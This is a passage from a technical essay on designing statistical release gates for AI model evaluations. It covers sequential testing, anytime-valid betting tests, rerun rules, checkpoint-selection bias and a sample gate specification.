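**√(cost of a new document ÷ cost of a question × (1 − r) ÷ r)**

With a correlation r of 0.3 between questions on the same document, five questions per document is about right if preparing a document takes ten times as much work as writing a question. If preparing a document takes no more work than writing a question, one or two questions per document is better.

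If the judge's errors could account for the whole margin, the developer should improve the grading first. Suppose the judge marks 3% of answers wrongly and the developer estimates this rate from a random sample of 200 human-labelled answers. After the score is corrected for these errors, uncertainty in the judge's error rates alone gives it a standard error of 0.013, however many items the suite has. Even with unlimited items, the developer would need at least 630 labelled answers to give the 0.868 candidate an 80% chance of passing the strict gate. A developer who has only 200 should get more labels before doing anything else.

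### Collecting more data instead of forcing a decision

If a gate always uses 500 items, a hopeless candidate takes as much testing as a close one. OIML mentions another possible decision, to measure again. The developer can set two limits on the first score, so that a candidate passes above the upper limit, fails below the lower one, and is tested on more items if it scores in between.

Checking the results twice gives a bad candidate two chances to pass by luck, so each check has to be stricter. A simple way to do this is to allow a 2.5% chance of a false pass at each check, so that the total can't exceed 5%. In the running example, the developer tests the candidate on 500 items, passes it if it scores 0.879 or more, and fails it if it scores below 0.84. If the score is in between, the developer adds 2,000 new items and passes the candidate if its score on all 2,500 is at least 0.863.

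| True score | Passes if the developer must decide after 500 items (required score 0.874) | Passes with the option of 2,000 more | Average number of items with that option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 96% | nearly 100% | 650 |
| 0.868 | 34% | 79% | 1,980 |
| Just below 0.85 | 5% | under 5% | 1,950 |
| 0.82 | almost never | almost never | 670 |

The two-look gate passes the close candidate about as often as a fixed suite of 2,060 items and needs about a third as many items for the clear cases. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, likewise finds that the savings from such methods depend on difficulty.

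The option to collect more data needs an end point, or a team can keep collecting until the candidate passes. *ParEvalLayer* (2026) describes a method for deciding from partly completed agent evaluations. Its policy can request more tasks until the budget runs out, and then promotes the system, rejects it or abstains. It also records which groups of tasks are still missing. The paper counts a promotion as false if the completed evaluation would have rejected the system. But the completed evaluation is noisy too, so agreement with it does not prove that a promotion was right.

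An abstention still has to lead to some action, such as keeping the current version or asking people to review the new one. Zeloni and colleagues have a separate outcome, "not evaluable", for cases that produced no results. This usefully separates crashed evaluations, which need repair, from borderline scores, which need more data or a judgment.

### Looking at the results as they come in

Suppose a developer checks the score after every 500 items, up to 2,500, and releases the candidate as soon as it is 1.645 standard errors above the cutoff. A candidate just below the cutoff then passes about 13% of the time, instead of the 5% expected with a single check. Pocock's correction, which comes from clinical trials, restores the 5% by requiring 2.12 standard errors at each of the five checks. In simulations with six equally good models, *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) found that two ordinary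 tests had error rates of 3.3% and 3.6% with a single planned check, and that the rates became too high only with repeated monitoring.

A developer who doesn't want to decide in advance how many times to check the results can use an anytime-valid test, which keeps the error rate under its limit however often anyone checks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tests several rules, including an anytime-valid test called PACE, which compares a candidate with the current version through a series of bets. PACE starts with a wealth of 1. On each item where the two versions get different results, it bets half its wealth that the candidate did better. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the versions are equally good, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore accept the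 candidate whenever the wealth reaches 20.

Eight wins in a row are enough. But betting half the wealth is too much when the improvement is small. If the candidate wins 60% of the changed items, the wealth tends to shrink, because even two wins for every loss raise it only slightly. The wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63%, so a developer who expects a lower win rate should place smaller bets.

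Flexible stopping can save a lot of work when most cases are clear. *Rank Confidence Sequences* used 6.2% of the full evaluation to determine which of 395 models were among the top three on MMLU. For the twenty highest-scoring models alone, it used 31% of their full evaluation.

The type of extra data still affects what the guarantee covers. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) repeats the whole benchmark until the evidence is strong enough, so its guarantee covers performance on that fixed benchmark. A release gate meant to cover new requests needs new items each time the results are checked.

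*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends a Bayesian approach, in which the developer can stop at any time without invalidating the conclusions. This holds for the probability that the candidate is good enough, given the starting assumptions, but the approach does not limit how often a particular bad candidate passes. That rate still rises with the number of times the developer checks the results. The paper also warns that the stopping decision can be unreliable if the developer chooses items in response to earlier results or if the model changes during the evaluation.

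### Reruns after a failure

Teams often rerun an evaluation after a narrow failure and rarely after a narrow pass. Consider a candidate with a true score of 0.832, which is as far below the cutoff as the running example is above it. These are its chances, and the good candidate's, under several rules with a plain cutoff of 0.85:

| Rule | True score 0.832 passes | True score 0.868 passes |
|---|---|---|
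| One measurement | 11% | 89% |
| At least one pass in three, new items each time | 30% | 99.9% |
| At least one pass in three, same items | 24% | 98% |
| At least two passes in three, new items each time | 3% | 97% |
| Average of three, new items each time | 2% | 98% |
| Average of three, same items | 7% | 93% |

Allowing two more attempts after a failure nearly triples the bad candidate's chance of release. Averaging the same three measurements reduces that chance to 2% and still passes the good candidate 98% of the time. So reruns are useful if every result is included in the average. The rows for the same items again assume that half of the variance comes from the answers.

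Barking Iguana's blog post *Turning a Golden-Set Score Into a Deployment Gate* proposes a rerun rule that is better than retrying until something passes. The team runs an unchanged system five times and uses the spread of its scores, 1.5 points in the example, as the tolerance. A change that scores at least as well as the current version passes, and one that scores more than 1.5 points worse fails. Anything in between gets one more run, and passes if that run is also no more than 1.5 points worse.

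If the spread is the gap between the highest and lowest of the five runs, the standard deviation is about 0.65 points. Ignoring noise in the current version's score, an unchanged system then passes 98% of the time, and one that is a full point worse passes 62% of the time. Because each night's score becomes the new reference, several such changes in a row could lower quality by several points without failing the gate. Barking Iguana compares with the current version because fixed limits go stale, and uses fixed limits only for harmful content and refusals. A team could also compare each candidate with one release from several months ago, which would reveal a slow decline.

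A rerun is also legitimate when something broke, such as a server. The team should identify the fault from the logs rather than from the low score, check passing runs for the same kinds of fault, and replace the whole faulty run.

### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

Training produces many checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions of a model, and a team naturally submits the one with the highest score. That score is partly luck. According to Hu and Tang, when candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score is on average 1.03 standard errors above the true score with four candidates and 1.77 with sixteen.

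Suppose sixteen checkpoints all have a true score of 0.832. If the developer tests each on a separate set of 500 items, the highest measured score averages about 0.858, and there is an 85% chance that at least one checkpoint reaches 0.85. Testing them all on the same items lowers that chance to about 51% if half of the variance comes from shared item difficulty, because an easy set of items helps every checkpoint equally.

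In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this bias for public leaderboards. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on it, and compared the winner's score in the sample with its score on the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which the method adjusts to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of them by less than this 0.9-point correction. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so cutting it to 0.3 points would take about 4,500 tasks.

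Reusing a small set over many rounds is much worse. Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps any version that scores better. After a full run, the score on 16 reused items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate items. With 256 reused items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They point out that a significance test loses its guarantee if the developer first picks the best candidate or has already used the items.

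A team can avoid the bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of items and testing only that checkpoint on another. In the example, the chosen checkpoint then passes a plain cutoff 11% of the time, as it would without any selection, and passes the strict limit of 0.874 only 0.2% of the time. Hu and Tang found that a similar rule, selecting on half the items and confirming on the other half, produced final systems no better than keeping every apparent improvement did. But they were trying to improve a system on a small budget, while a gate has to keep bad candidates out. Testing on even 64 unused items removed the average bias from their reported gains, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

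Repeated submissions raise the chance of a false pass even when each run uses fresh items. If a team submits ten different candidates, all just below the cutoff, a gate with a 5% false-pass rate will pass at least one of them about 40% of the time. The developer should therefore limit, or at least count, submissions. It should also retire items once a team has used them to improve a model.

### A written specification

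Kaur recommends registering the decision criteria before the evaluation, and Barking Iguana recommends naming in advance who may overrule the gate. For the running example, a specification could read as follows:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | The true weighted score on new requests of the listed kinds is at least 0.85. |
| Weights | Task 0.5, safety 0.3, honesty 0.2. |
| Error limits | A candidate below 0.85 passes at most 5% of the time. One at 0.868 passes about 80% of the time. |
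| First look | Test 300 task, 100 safety and 100 honesty items that nobody has used in development. Pass at 1.96 standard errors above 0.85 (0.879 if the items are independent). Fail below 0.84. Otherwise continue. |
| Second look | Add 2,000 new items in the same proportions, or 5,000 if they come in fives with a correlation of 0.3. Pass if all items together score at least 1.96 standard errors above 0.85. Otherwise fail. |
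| Safety minimum | Fail any candidate that passes fewer than 90% of the safety items at the look that decides. |
| Standard error | Calculate it from the item scores, treating each document as a cluster. |
| Grader | Fix its version and instructions. Check it against human labels for this candidate and correct known errors before applying the limits. |
| Selection | Choose the checkpoint on other items before the first look. Report how many candidates the team has submitted. |
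| Reruns | Repeat a run only after a logged fault, whatever its score, and replace all its results. |
| Overrides | The head of safety may release a failed candidate once, with a written reason. Review the number of overrides every quarter. |
| Records | Keep the versions of the model, items, prompts and grader, the settings, every answer and grade, and the decision. |
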